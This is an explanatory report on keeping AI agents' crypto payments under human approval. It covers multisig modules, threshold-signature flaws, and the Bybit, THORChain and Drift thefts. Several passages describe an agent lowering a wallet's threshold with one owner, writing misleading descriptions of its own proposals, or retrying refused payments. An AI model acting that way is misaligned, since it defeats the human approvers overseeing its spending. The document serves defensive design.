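A module can let one key empty a wallet that otherwise requires three signatures. A module is a separate contract that the owners authorize to move the wallet's funds under its own rules. Safe's *What is a module?* gives the example of a 3-of-5 wallet with a module that lets an administrator control it with a single signature. Once the owners have approved a module, it can make any number of payments without the wallet checking their signatures. Safe warns that a malicious module can fully compromise a wallet.

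Some modules deliberately create exceptions to this separation. An allowance module lets a particular key spend up to a set amount, for instance each day, without any approver. Safe publishes a guide to setting up an agent with such a limit.

An agent could also get around the separation through a change to the wallet's settings. Safe's owners can add an owner or lower the threshold with the same number of signatures that they need for a payment. In the 2-of-3 wallet, the agent and Ana could therefore reduce the threshold to one, and the agent could then pay anyone without asking. This makes carelessly approving a settings change worse than carelessly approving a payment.

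Owners can also replace the wallet's code. Safe's *Overview* explains that each wallet is a small contract that runs code from a larger shared contract. The delegatecall command lets a transaction run outside code as though it were the wallet's own. This is useful for combining several payments into one transaction, but the outside code can also change the rules for who controls the wallet. In 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit unknowingly approved a transaction that did this.

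Recovery arrangements need the same scrutiny. A recovery module restores access to a multisig wallet when owners lose their keys, so whoever controls it may be able to take over the wallet. Backups of key shares create a similar risk in a threshold scheme. An employee who keeps backups of two shares from a 2-of-3 scheme can sign alone.

Safe's wallets can also have guards, contracts that run extra checks before and after a transaction. A guard could, for example, block any change to the threshold. But a guard on owner-approved transactions does not cover payments by modules, which need their own guard. A faulty guard can also lock the funds.

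Kim's draft standard restrains the agent by giving it a separate wallet that the owner funds and administers. The owner can withdraw the money or remove the agent's key at any time, while the agent's wallet has no rights over the owner's. People do not approve each payment, but a deceived agent can lose only what the owner has put in its wallet.

### Parity, 2017

The contract that counts the signatures can be faulty. A popular Ethereum multisig wallet made by Parity Technologies, a blockchain software company, failed twice in four months. On July 19, 2017, a thief used a flaw in the contract to take 153,037 ETH, then worth about $30 million, from three wallets without the owners' signatures (Palladino, 2017).

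Parity released a corrected version the next day. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017), every multisig wallet created after that had its own lightweight contract and used a much larger library contract that all the wallets shared. Parity had derived the library from an ordinary wallet with as few changes as possible, to stay close to code that others had audited. As a result, the library could still have an owner and still contained a function for shutting itself down.

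On November 6 a user took ownership of the library and shut it down, apparently by accident, although one of the affected companies called it deliberate. Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017), which quotes Parity's post-mortem, reports that this froze 513,774 ETH in 587 wallets. At the price a week later, the ether was worth about $170 million. The owners still had their keys, but no number of signatures could move the money because the code that checked signatures was gone.

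A contributor had warned Parity about the library in August and recommended a change. Parity considered the change a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later update. After the freeze, Parity stopped offering new multisig wallets, commissioned another external audit and set up an operational security team. Other Ethereum users opposed *EIP-999*, a proposal to restore the library in a form that nobody could claim or shut down. Wieczner (2019) reported in *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency* that more than 500,000 ETH were still frozen in March 2019.

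Hundreds of separate wallets failed together because they depended on one piece of code. Safe's wallets also share a contract to keep each one cheap to create, and a serious flaw in that contract could affect all the wallets that use it. Adding signers to a wallet does not reduce this risk.

### Flaws in threshold-signature software

In August 2023, two security teams separately showed that one dishonest participant could obtain the whole key in many threshold wallets. Fireblocks (2023), which sells such wallets, named the flaws it found BitForge. They affected two widely used signing methods, GG18 and GG20, and some implementations of a third, Lindell17. Dozens of providers were affected, including Coinbase's wallet service and the wallet company Zengo, which both fixed the problem. Cryptographers revised the academic papers that contained errors.

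Blockworks, a news outlet, reported that an attacker could extract the key from some implementations after 16 signatures, while others might require a billion. It attributed the Lindell17 flaw to companies departing from the published method. An abstract for a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST (2023) describes four such attacks, one of which needed a single signature. It says this type of software runs the wallets of Coinbase, Binance, BitGo and other companies that serve thousands of financial institutions.

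The security company Verichains disclosed the other group of flaws, TSSHOCK, a day after BitForge and listed nine affected implementations. Developers had fixed at least five, but those of Axelar and ING Bank remained unfixed, and Zengo had stopped maintaining its version. Most of the nine had passed security audits. A 2019 audit of Binance's popular library had reported one of the underlying weaknesses but rated it low in severity.

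Verichains also warned that installing a fix is not enough. An attack could leave no trace, so a company cannot know whether someone obtained its key before the fix. Verichains advised users of affected software to create new keys and move their assets to new wallets.

Newer methods have had problems too. Gennaro and Goldfeder, who designed GG18 and GG20, now direct developers to a successor called CGGMP21. Varlakov's *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* describes two flaws in it that became known in 2025. The original paper left out a check that its security proof assumed, and without this check an attacker might extract the full key. The other flaw could arise when the parties prepared part of a signature in advance and then signed a hash without seeing the transaction behind it. An attacker might then turn that signature into a valid one for a transaction the parties never approved.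 Varlakov's company, Dfns, added the missing check, changed its software to prevent the dangerous combination, and reported no losses.

Trail of Bits' *NEAR One Robust ECDSA*, a February 2026 security review, found ten issues in NEAR One's threshold software. The two most serious could expose the secret key. Peterson classes the NEAR network as safe from the flaws in GG20 because it uses a different family of methods, but it could still have flaws of its own.

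The largest loss among these cases came on May 15, 2026, at THORChain, a network that swaps assets between blockchains. THORChain held its assets in five vaults, each controlled by a key split among many independent operators. An operator who had joined two days earlier reconstructed the full key of one vault and took about $10.7 million.

THORChain published the cause in July. The thief had combined three weaknesses in a modified copy of Binance's library. Binance had fixed two of them in 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain had not adopted the newer versions because each weakness seemed minor on its own. In late 2025, THORChain's team had checked its software against BitForge and TSSHOCK and concluded that neither attack applied. The thief also caused an unusually large share of failed signing attempts, which could have been an early warning, but nobody was tracking failures by operator.

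Before signing a payment, the THORChain operators' software also simulated its effect and refused to sign if it would leave the vault short of funds. This check should have stopped the theft, but it never ran because the thief had the full key and no longer needed the other operators to sign. Another check detected the missing money within minutes, too late to stop the transfer. A spending rule inside signing software protects an account only if nobody can sign without that software.

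THORChain released a fix, began monitoring failed signings and decided to move away from GG20. It is also considering vaults that need two keys, each protected by a different type of cryptography, so that one mathematical flaw could no longer compromise a vault by itself.

Peterson quotes the wallet-security specialist Taylor Monahan, who thinks nobody should use threshold ECDSA for real money, but says most researchers object only to the older methods. Peterson considers it an open question whether any version is safe in a network like THORChain, where anyone who puts up enough money can become an operator.

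A company is in a better position than THORChain because it chooses who holds its key shares. But an outsider might deceive an AI agent or take over the computer it runs on. In a multisig, the outsider couldn't derive Ana's or Ben's key from the agent's, so would still need Ana or Ben to sign. If the agent holds a share in threshold software with a flaw like THORChain's, whoever controls its computer might obtain the whole key and need no human approval. A company can avoid this by letting the agent submit proposals without giving it a share.

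## What the approver sees and what the signature covers

A multisig contract counts signatures without verifying what the signers thought they were signing. An approval constrains an agent only if the payment on the approver's screen, the payment their signature covers, and the payment that takes effect are the same.

Before Ana signs the 1 ETH payment to the translator, it reaches her in four forms. The agent writes a message, such as "Paying the translator for the March brochure". Safe's web page shows a recipient, an amount and a button. Her signing device, a small gadget that stores her key and never passes it to the computer, shows whatever it can decode from the data it receives. The fourth form is the data itself, which the device signs and the contract executes.

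The contract guarantees that the executed data match the signed data, but not that the signed data match what Ana saw.

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by people, companies and agents, calls its version of the requirement "What You See Is What You Authorize". The protocol computes one hash from the payer, payee, destination, amount, currency, fees, expiry time, a hash of the invoice or stated purpose, and other details. The approval and the payment instruction both carry this hash, and the software that submits the payment recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. Any material change requires a new approval. This would give bank payments a guarantee like the one a Safe contract provides, but the approver still depends on a screen to show the details behind the hash.

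Blind signing means signing a transaction when the signer's device does not show its real effect in readable form. *TxSum* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 16 cryptocurrency users and found blind signing widespread even among experienced ones. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 wallet users about what they look at before signing. Of these users, 78% checked the amount and 71% checked the recipient's address, but users rarely checked the expiry time or which blockchain the request was for. When asked what they trust, 64% named familiar wallets or brands, and only 32% relied on contract data they could verify.

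Checking the amount and the address is sensible for a simple payment like the translator's. The check can fail when a transaction runs another contract's code, because the approver may then learn little from the amount and the address about what the transaction will do.

### Bybit, February 2025

On February 21, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving ether out of its cold wallet, which held reserves kept away from day-to-day systems. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that three of the six signers on the wallet, a Safe multisig, approved the transaction. One of them, Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou, thought it was a routine transfer, according to a New York Times report republished as Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Thirty minutes later, Bybit's finance chief phoned him to say that all the ether was gone. The theft of about $1.46 billion was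 the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea.

CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarizes a livestream Zhou gave two hours after the theft. He said that he was the last to sign, and that the page had Safe's genuine web address and showed the right destination and transaction data. He said he then signed on a Ledger device without checking the data on its screen. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analytics company Chainalysis gives a similar account of the signers as a group.

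The thieves had altered the page that Safe's servers sent to Bybit's signers. It displayed the planned transfer but passed a different transaction to the signers' devices. That transaction used delegatecall to run outside code, which replaced the wallet's code with a version the thieves controlled. The transaction itself moved no ether, but it let the thieves empty the wallet without any more signatures.

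*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) compares how the planned and actual transactions would look on a browser wallet and on one model of signing device. Both the wallet and the device support EIP-712, a standard that lets a wallet show data as named fields. The standard doesn't translate instructions nested inside a field, so the most important part still appears as a long string of characters. Rivas and colleagues think a signer could easily mistake one request for the other.

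Some differences were visible. The operation field changed from 0 to 1, the code for delegatecall, although Bybit had approved a legitimate delegatecall transaction on January 14. The amount field was zero, which should have looked odd to anyone expecting to send a large sum of ether. However, the nested instruction imitated an ordinary token transfer, so even a signer who decoded its name would have seen nothing alarming. According to Curvegrid, Ledger's basic hardware wallets could not show key details of a Safe transaction in readable form.

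The other two signers gave Bybit no extra protection against the altered page. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit, found the malicious code on every computer used to start or sign the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

Safe's server also lacked a check that might have exposed the mismatch. Rivas and colleagues infer that the server stored the planned transfer with a signature for the other transaction, and so passed a false proposal to the remaining signers. Safe has since changed the server to reject proposals with mismatched signatures.

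### Bybit and Safe blame each other

Bybit (2025) announced on February 27 that outside investigators had found no sign that its own systems were compromised. It blamed a Safe developer's stolen credentials, which it said had allowed the attacker to "totally deceive signers". In June, Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) still attributed the theft to a compromised external service.

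Safe accepted that the attack came through a developer's machine. But the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code, and described the difficulty of verifying transactions as a challenge for the whole industry.

Commentators criticized both Safe and Bybit. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, called Safe's explanation vague and asked whether Bybit's signers had blind signed or failed to verify the transaction properly. TokenPost reports that a source told CoinDesk Bybit could have prevented the theft by not blind signing. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, which sells a competing product, told the New York Times that Safe's tool suited hobbyists better than exchanges with billions in deposits. Safe's product chief, Rahul Rumalla, replied that some of the largest organizations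 in the industry rely on Safe, and that his team had added new protections.

Zhou accepted some of the blame, according to Márquez in *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*. He said Bybit had noticed compatibility problems between Safe and its security systems three or four months earlier. "We should have upgraded and moved away from Safe," he said.

The two companies' main claims are compatible. Safe's published code may have been sound, but its servers sent Bybit's signers a page that differed from it. Bybit's computers may have been secure until they loaded that page, but Bybit had chosen a procedure that let signers approve over a billion dollars relying only on one supplier's website. Safe was responsible for the false display, and Bybit for having no effective check on it. Bybit also bore the immediate cost and had to borrow from other firms and use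 its reserves to meet customers' withdrawals.

### Radiant, DMM Bitcoin and the total losses

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, had lost about $50 million in a similar way on October 16, 2024. According to CertiK, the fault in that case lay in several developers' own computers. Safe's page on those computers displayed legitimate transactions while the signing devices received malicious ones. The developers reviewed the transactions by eye and ran simulations, but neither check revealed a problem.

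Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) groups Radiant with DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange robbed in 2024, and WazirX, an Indian exchange. It says that in all three cases thieves took money from multisig wallets without stealing the private keys. Ledger does not describe what DMM Bitcoin's approvers saw, so that case is weaker evidence about displays than Radiant or Bybit. WazirX lost $230 million in July 2024 and then argued with its wallet provider, Liminal Custody, over who was to blame. CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who's to Blame* (2025) compares that argument to the one between Bybit and Safe.

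Hacken, a blockchain security company, estimated that thefts and exploits cost the crypto industry over $2 billion in the first half of 2025. It attributed most of the major cases to mismanaged multisig wallets and tampering with interfaces, according to CoinDesk's *Multisig Failures Dominate as $2B Is Lost in Web3 Hacks* (2025). Bybit's $1.46 billion loss makes up as much as 73% of that total. For the full year, The Block's *From Bybit to GMX* (2026) counts $2.2 billion in losses from the ten largest incidents, including $1.4 billion from Bybit. These sums show how much one false display can cost, but they are a poor guide to how often approvers encounter one.

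### Making transactions readable

One remedy is for the signing device to explain the transaction in words, which wallet companies call clear signing. ERC-7730 is a proposed Ethereum standard, initiated by Ledger, for supplying those words. Someone who knows a contract writes a file that tells wallets what each of its functions does and how to display each value. A device with the right file can show "Send 500 USDC" and the recipient where it would otherwise show a string of characters. (USDC is a token worth one dollar.)

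The standard only helps with contracts that someone has described. Peng and colleagues collected 187 complex Ethereum transactions from 2025, and 20.2% of the contracts involved had no verified list of their functions, let alone a plain-language description. Wallets also have to decide whose descriptions to trust, because a thief could write a misleading one.

At Bybit, a device with a good description of Safe's contract could have warned that the transaction would run code from outside that contract. It could not have explained what the thieves' code would do, since nobody trustworthy had described it. In such cases, the device should show a message that it cannot explain the transaction, and the signer should refuse to sign, but signers who see that message every week will probably learn to ignore it.

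Qin and Duan tested how much a readable display changes what people sign. They showed experienced wallet users six requests each in a simulated wallet. Half saw an ordinary screen modeled on MetaMask, a popular browser wallet. The other half also saw a plain-language summary, highlighted fields and a colored risk label. The table gives the share who signed.

| Request | Risk | Signed with ordinary screen | Signed with decoded screen |
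|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organization | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Let another party spend unlimited tokens | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The decoded screen made people more willing to sign harmless requests and less willing to sign dangerous ones. Overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. But more than one in six still signed the phishing request, and many turned down the medium-risk token swap.

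Qin and Duan report 64 participants in each group, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and some of their statistical tests also imply about 103 people in total. The difference on the unlimited-spending request is large enough to matter with either count. A bigger limitation is that no real money was at stake. The study also can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the colored label, which participants mentioned most often. One participant worried about relying on the explanations: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

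### Checking the transaction by another route

Signers can also check a transaction whose details their device cannot display in readable form. Many devices display the transaction's hash before signing. A signer can enter the intended details into a separate program, compute the hash there and compare it with the one on the device. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends doing this on a separate, secure computer and comparing every character.

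This check could have exposed the Bybit transaction. The planned transfer and the replacement of the wallet's code had different details and therefore different hashes. But comparing hashes is tedious because each one usually appears as 64 letters and digits, and people may check only the first few. The check also tests only whether two descriptions of a transaction agree. If an agent proposes paying a fraudster and the page displays that payment accurately, the hashes will match.

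A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and reports what would change. For the translator's payment, it should show 1 ETH leaving the wallet and arriving at her address. A simulation of the transaction that Bybit's signers received could have shown that it would move no ether and would change the wallet's code, unlike a routine transfer.

Simulations have two main weaknesses. First, the simulator may not receive the same data as the signing device. Radiant's simulations looked normal while the devices were receiving something else, so a signer should take the data for the simulation from the device or check that the hashes match. Second, the blockchain's state can change between the simulation and the payment. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a transfer whose amount depends on a price that the contract looks up at execution, so the amount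 can change even though the signed data stay the same.

CertiK also recommends a second device that verifies the transaction data independently. A clean laptop might have revealed the trick at Radiant, where the signers' own computers were compromised. But at Bybit, a second laptop that opened the same Safe page could have shown the same false transfer. The second device therefore needs different software and its own way of obtaining the data.

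Ledger uses a dedicated approval device with its own screen, connected by a protected channel to the hardware that holds the company's keys. That hardware interprets the transaction itself, so a false web page cannot change what the approver reads. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, relies on a trusted display for a similar reason. Ledger's claim that only its own product can offer this protection today goes too far, but the principle applies to any vendor's device. A trusted screen must still show the facts the approver needs, which the warning Citibank's staff saw before the Revlon payment did not.

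A company can also make transactions easier to display by limiting what its wallet can do. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only to send ether and tokens, and that a simpler contract built for those two tasks could have produced readable requests without delegatecall. The three executives would not have had to recognize the dangerous option, because the wallet would not have offered it. The drawback is that the company would need a different wallet or a new contract for anything else, which may be acceptable for an agent that only pays invoices.

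### When the agent explains its own proposal

An agent that proposes a payment can usually also write the explanation that the approver reads. That explanation may be wrong even if nobody is trying to steal anything, because the agent might describe the payment it meant to prepare and overlook a wrong digit in the address. The agent might also repeat a false claim from a forged invoice.

The closest evidence on this problem comes from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. Each proposal includes a description in ordinary language and the code that will run if it passes. Few voters can read the code, so most rely on the description.

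Cai and colleagues examined more than 10,000 executed DAO proposals on Ethereum. In 69 of them, fewer than 1%, the code did something the description concealed and the intent was clearly malicious. These 69 proposals involved more than 500 ETH in total, and the projects involved have confirmed nine of them. In another 475, the mismatch between code and description looked irresponsible rather than malicious. Voters had approved the proposals in both groups. These rates may not carry over to a company's agent, which is a different kind of proposer from a DAO member.

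The method that Cai and colleagues used to find the mismatches could also help approvers of agents' payments. Their software simulates a proposal to list every action it would take. A language model must then find a passage in the description that justifies each action, and any action without one counts as a warning sign. This works better than asking the model whether the description and the code agree overall. In tests, the method caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct. When an adversary with some knowledge of the system wrote evasive descriptions, the method still stopped about 80% of them.

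It is safer to generate the approver's description from the transaction itself, using software that the agent does not control. For the translator's payment, this software would show that 1 ETH will leave the company's wallet, which address will receive it, and that no settings will change. The transaction does not show that the address belongs to the translator or that the company owes her money, so her name should come from an address book that the agent cannot edit, and the reason for the payment from the invoice. The agent can still add its own explanation, as long as the screen labels it as the agent's.

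Another AI system can write the description if its claims are checked against the transaction. Peng and colleagues built a system in which one component examines each token movement and marks those it is unsure about, a second looks up documentation for them, and a third drafts a summary. A fourth removes any claims that the transaction's recorded steps do not support. When a contract has no published list of functions, the system uses cautious wording and warns the reader. In a user test, its explanations raised the rejection rate for malicious transactions from 36% to 88%, and people rejected few harmless ones.

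Some tools already require a person to review and sign the transactions an agent proposes. Ethereum.org lists *request-wallet-sign*, a small program that takes transaction details from an agent and opens a page with a decoded summary in plain English. The user reviews the summary and signs with their own wallet, so the agent never holds the key. The summary describes the transaction details rather than the agent's reasons. By default, the page runs on the local computer. An agent that can change files there might be able to change the page, so the user should still check the wallet's own screen. The program had 44 weekly downloads when ethereum.org reviewed the listing in July 2026, so it doesn't show that the design is widely used.

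*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a more general protocol in which a person confirms an agent's decision before anything acts on it. A signed object carries the confirmation between systems. The person can also supply information the task requires, such as an account number, without revealing it to the agent. CHEQ was an internet draft, which anyone can submit for discussion as a possible internet standard. It expired in April 2026 without being adopted.

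Confirmation alone can't achieve CHEQ's stated aim of guaranteeing that an agent's hallucinations never lead to unwanted actions. A signature can show that nobody altered the object after the person confirmed it, but if the agent invented a plausible account number and the person didn't notice, the signed object will contain the invented number.

### When the transaction changes after the review

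In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents, a developer described a less obvious gap in the gateway they run, which asks a person to approve when an agent wants to send a transaction. The person reviews the agent's request in readable form, including the recipient and the amount. After the person approves, the gateway calls the same tool again with the same inputs to get fresh transaction data. MetaMask then shows the fresh transaction, and the person signs it.

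The developer had a practical reason for this. When an agent swaps one token for another, the transaction contains a price, and prices move while the agent waits for approval. A swap with an outdated price may fail.

The person in this process first approves a request, such as "swap 1 ETH for USDC", and then signs a transaction that the tool produces after that approval. If 1 ETH was worth 3,000 USDC at the first step and 2,700 at the second, the request is unchanged but the result is 10% worse. The wallet gives the person a chance to notice, but they may think they have already done the review, and the wallet's screen may be harder to read than the first one. A faulty or compromised tool could also return a transaction that does something else. In the process the developer described, no software compares the transaction with the approved request.

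The developer listed other gaps. The gateway ran no simulation, and the agent could fill in the risk summary field or leave it empty. Pressing "cancel" did not clearly refuse the request, so the agent might treat it as a temporary failure and try again. The approver would then have to refuse the same payment repeatedly, and a single approval would let it through.

*Provable Authority* would require a new approval after a material change, such as a new price. This is safe, but the price of a swap could change again before each signature, so the approver might have to keep starting over. The approver could instead approve limits, for example "swap 1 ETH for at least 2,950 USDC, and send the proceeds to the company's own wallet". The gateway could then fetch a new price as often as needed, and the contract would reject any result below the minimum. The signed data must include the minimum, because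 a limit that appears only on the screen does not bind the contract. The translator's payment doesn't need this flexibility, because its recipient and amount should be the same before and after the review.

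## How long an approval stays valid

The reasons for approving a transaction can also stop applying before it is submitted, even if the transaction itself hasn't changed. Suppose Ana adds the last signature to the translator's payment on Monday, but nobody submits it to the blockchain. On Tuesday the translator drops out of the job. If the approval has no time limit, anyone with a copy of the signed transaction can still submit it on Friday, and Ana may have no way to take her signature back.

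Whoever holds a signed transaction chooses when it takes effect, and that choice is worth money. If a company signs an offer to sell 1 ETH for 2,950 USDC and sets no deadline, the buyer can wait until 1 ETH is worth 3,500 USDC and gain 550 USDC. Traders normally charge for an option like this. A thief who obtains the signed transaction can also wait to submit it until nobody is watching.

### Thirty seconds, or no limit at all

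The Solana blockchain supports both short-lived and open-ended approvals. An ordinary Solana transaction includes the hash of a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once about 150 newer blocks have followed. Solana's *Transaction Confirmation & Expiration* puts this window at 60 to 90 seconds, based on a new block every 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. According to Solana Foundation's *Reduced Slot Times* (2026), the interval has been 0.2 seconds since October 9, 2026, so an ordinary transaction now expires after about 30 seconds.

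Thirty seconds is too short for some approvers. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces* explains that custodians, firms that hold assets for others, needed more time to produce a signature. Solana's payments guide gives two more reasons to allow extra time, scheduled payments and approvers in different time zones, and notes that a signed check doesn't expire in 90 seconds. But the writer of a check can ask the bank to stop payment, and a US bank can refuse to pay a check more than six months old.

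Solana's answer was the durable nonce, a value stored in its own account on the ledger. A transaction that includes this value in place of a recent block's hash stays valid until the value changes, even if that takes a year. Executing the transaction "advances" the nonce, or replaces the stored value, so nobody can run the transaction twice. Solana's *Durable Nonces* explains that each account names an authority, the key that can advance the nonce. If the authority advances it before the transaction executes, the transaction becomes void.

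### Drift, April 1, 2026

Drift Protocol is a trading and lending platform on Solana. A five-person Security Council controlled its settings through a multisig, and any two members could approve a change. On April 1, 2026, thieves used approvals from two members to make themselves the platform's administrator, then took about $285 million in 12 minutes. Drift later listed $295.7 million in stolen assets.

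The approvals used in the Drift Protocol theft were signed before it took place. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that four durable nonce accounts appeared on the ledger on March 23, two linked to council members and two controlled by the thieves. BlockSec concludes that two members had already signed by then. The thieves held the signed transactions instead of submitting them immediately.

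On March 27 the council changed a member and moved to a new multisig. This cancelled the first approvals, which were valid only for the old one. Apparently nobody at Drift knew there was anything to cancel. By March 30 another nonce account had appeared, linked to a member of the new council. By then the thieves again had the two approvals they needed, and this time nothing cancelled them. BlockSec suggests that the handover may even have helped the thieves, because council members expect administrative requests during one.

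The council also had no timelock, a mandatory delay between approval and execution. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* and Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* both say the March 27 change removed an earlier delay, which Range describes as typically 24 to 72 hours.

At about 16:05 UTC on April 1, a minute after Drift had made a routine test withdrawal, the thieves submitted two signed transactions. The first created a proposal to replace the administrator and recorded one approval. The second, about two seconds later, added the other approval and carried out the change. Anyone watching the ledger had only those two seconds to see the proposal before it took effect. As administrators, the thieves made the platform accept a nearly worthless token as collateral, raised the withdrawal limits and borrowed its real assets.

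Drift warned its users about two hours after the takeover, according to the research firm Four Pillars. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) puts the pause at 18:31:47 UTC, nearly two and a half hours after the takeover.

It is unclear what the two members thought they were approving. BlockSec blames misleading requests, and Four Pillars infers from Drift's phrase "transaction misrepresentation" that the requests looked like routine work. Nexus Mutual says the thieves obtained the approvals through compromised devices. These accounts could both be true, as the Radiant theft showed, but neither describes what the members saw on their screens, so it is unclear whether this was blind signing. Drift (2026) reported in June that the security firm Mandiant attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but did not explain what the members saw.

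In its first statement, quoted in Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026), Drift called this "a novel attack involving durable nonces". The security firm OtterSec had already described the risk in *Solana Multisig Security* (2025), published on February 22, 2025, the day after the Bybit theft. The paper warned that if a team's signers can't see what they are signing, or how many times, an attacker could collect their signatures on durable nonce transactions and use them at any later time.

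OtterSec proposed a procedure for such a team. The team first checks the ledger to make sure no signer has a durable nonce account. One person then signs and submits a transaction, and everyone waits two minutes for any other signature from that session to expire. If nothing unexpected appears on the ledger, the next person signs. This check might have revealed the nonce accounts linked to Drift's council members, which were public for days before the theft.

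### What Drift and Solana have changed

Drift made timelocks on sensitive operations a condition of its relaunch and promised alerts for unusual proposals. Its new rules require signers to use dedicated devices and check each transaction outside the main signing interface. They also disable durable nonces for every signer. The platform has since renamed itself Velocity DEX, according to The Defiant's *Drift Protocol Rebrands to Velocity DEX Ahead of Relaunch*.

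Solana may abolish durable nonces. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) describes a draft proposal of November 5 that would require every transaction to use a recent block's hash. The proposal's stated aim is to simplify the rules for validating transactions, which it links to past bugs, not to prevent another incident like Drift's. A fault in the handling of durable nonces stopped the network for about four and a half hours in 2022. Chainstack's *Solana Durable Nonces* noted on November 12 that the feature still worked and had no removal date.

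Custodians will still need time to approve transactions. The draft names two programs that could support delayed signing instead. A team that adopts either one should check whether its approvals expire.

### Letting approvals lapse, or taking them back

Of the common safeguards, only a short expiry works if nobody notices anything wrong. With one, an approval that a thief obtained on March 30 would have been useless on April 1. A short expiry is less convenient for approvers, who have to be available at the right moment and start again if they miss it. It also can't stop a bad transaction that someone submits immediately.

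Approvers in different time zones can still use short-lived signatures if the ledger stores each approval. Squads, the multisig software that Drift used, works this way. A member in Tokyo can approve a proposal with an ordinary transaction, and a member in New York can do the same eight hours later. Each signature has to reach the network within 30 seconds, but the recorded approval stays with the proposal. Everyone can see the first approval before the second is given. The proposal needs its own deadline, or it could remain half-approved for months.

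Revocation lets an approver cancel an approval that hasn't taken effect yet, without slowing down good payments. With a durable nonce, the approver does this by advancing the nonce, which tempxyz recommends in *Durable Nonces* for users who no longer want a pending transaction to go through. To revoke in time, the approver has to realize the approval was a mistake and get the cancellation onto the ledger before the payment. BlockSec points out that only the nonce's authority can advance it, so the approver also needs that authority's key.

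Drift's council members could hardly revoke approvals they didn't know they had given. A team can reduce this problem by cancelling all outstanding approvals on a schedule, for example every Friday and whenever a signer leaves. The change of council on March 27 accidentally cancelled the outstanding approvals. If Drift had cancelled them again on the morning of April 1, the thieves would have needed new signatures. But after each cancellation, people have to approve any pending legitimate payments again.

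### Checking the facts again before paying

Software can recheck an approved payment just before executing it, as the UT Austin slides recommend. For an invoice, it could confirm that the supplier hasn't withdrawn the bill, that nobody has paid it already, that the supplier's account number is unchanged and that both approvers still work for the company. These checks take seconds. A payment that fails any check must be approved again, so the company should check only facts that would change the decision.

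This safeguard works without anyone watching the payment, but only against problems that someone anticipated. A program that checks whether an invoice is still open won't detect that the supplier went bankrupt that morning. The facts also have to come from records that the agent can't edit. Rechecking the signatures alone would not have helped Drift, because on April 1 the signatures were valid and the signers were still on the council.

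### Timelocks and guardians

An expiry sets the latest time at which a transaction can take effect, and a timelock sets the earliest. If a company approves a payment at time *a*, with a delay *D* and then a window *W* in which to execute it, the payment can take effect only at a time *t* such that:

a + D ≤ t ≤ a + D + W

Drift's council had a *D* of zero, and the durable nonces removed any limit on *W*.

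The delay has to start when the approved transaction becomes visible to others. The thieves had their second set of approvals by March 30, so a 24-hour delay counted from the signatures would have run out before April 1. The same delay would have held back the change of administrator until the afternoon of April 2 if it had started when the ledger recorded the second approval.

A timelock slows down every transaction it covers, including urgent repairs. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for changes to a platform's core settings, which are rare enough to wait. A two-day delay on every payment would be much harder to accept. Teams can handle emergencies by letting one person pause the system immediately and requiring the full procedure to restart it.

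Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against crypto losses, lists six controls, including a timelock of 24 to 48 hours, and says any one of them would have changed the outcome at Drift. That is probably too confident, because Drift might not have noticed a waiting proposal in time. It noticed the theft within about two hours, but missing money is much easier to notice than a waiting proposal. The first nonce accounts had been public for nine days without anyone stopping the thieves. A timelock would have given Drift time to act, and the alerts it now plans would have made it more likely to use that time.

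Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, has a control called the Governor, which delayed two of the thieves' transfers until late July. At the prices in Drift's list of losses, these transfers were worth about $5.3 million, less than 2% of the total stolen.

During a delay, someone needs the power to cancel. If cancelling takes as many signatures as approving, someone who spots a problem at midnight has to wake colleagues and persuade them. One solution is a guardian, a person or program that can cancel a waiting transaction alone but can't approve or start one. Suppose each of three people independently has a 60% chance of noticing a bad payment in time. If any of them can cancel it, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If cancelling takes two of them, the chance falls to about 65%.

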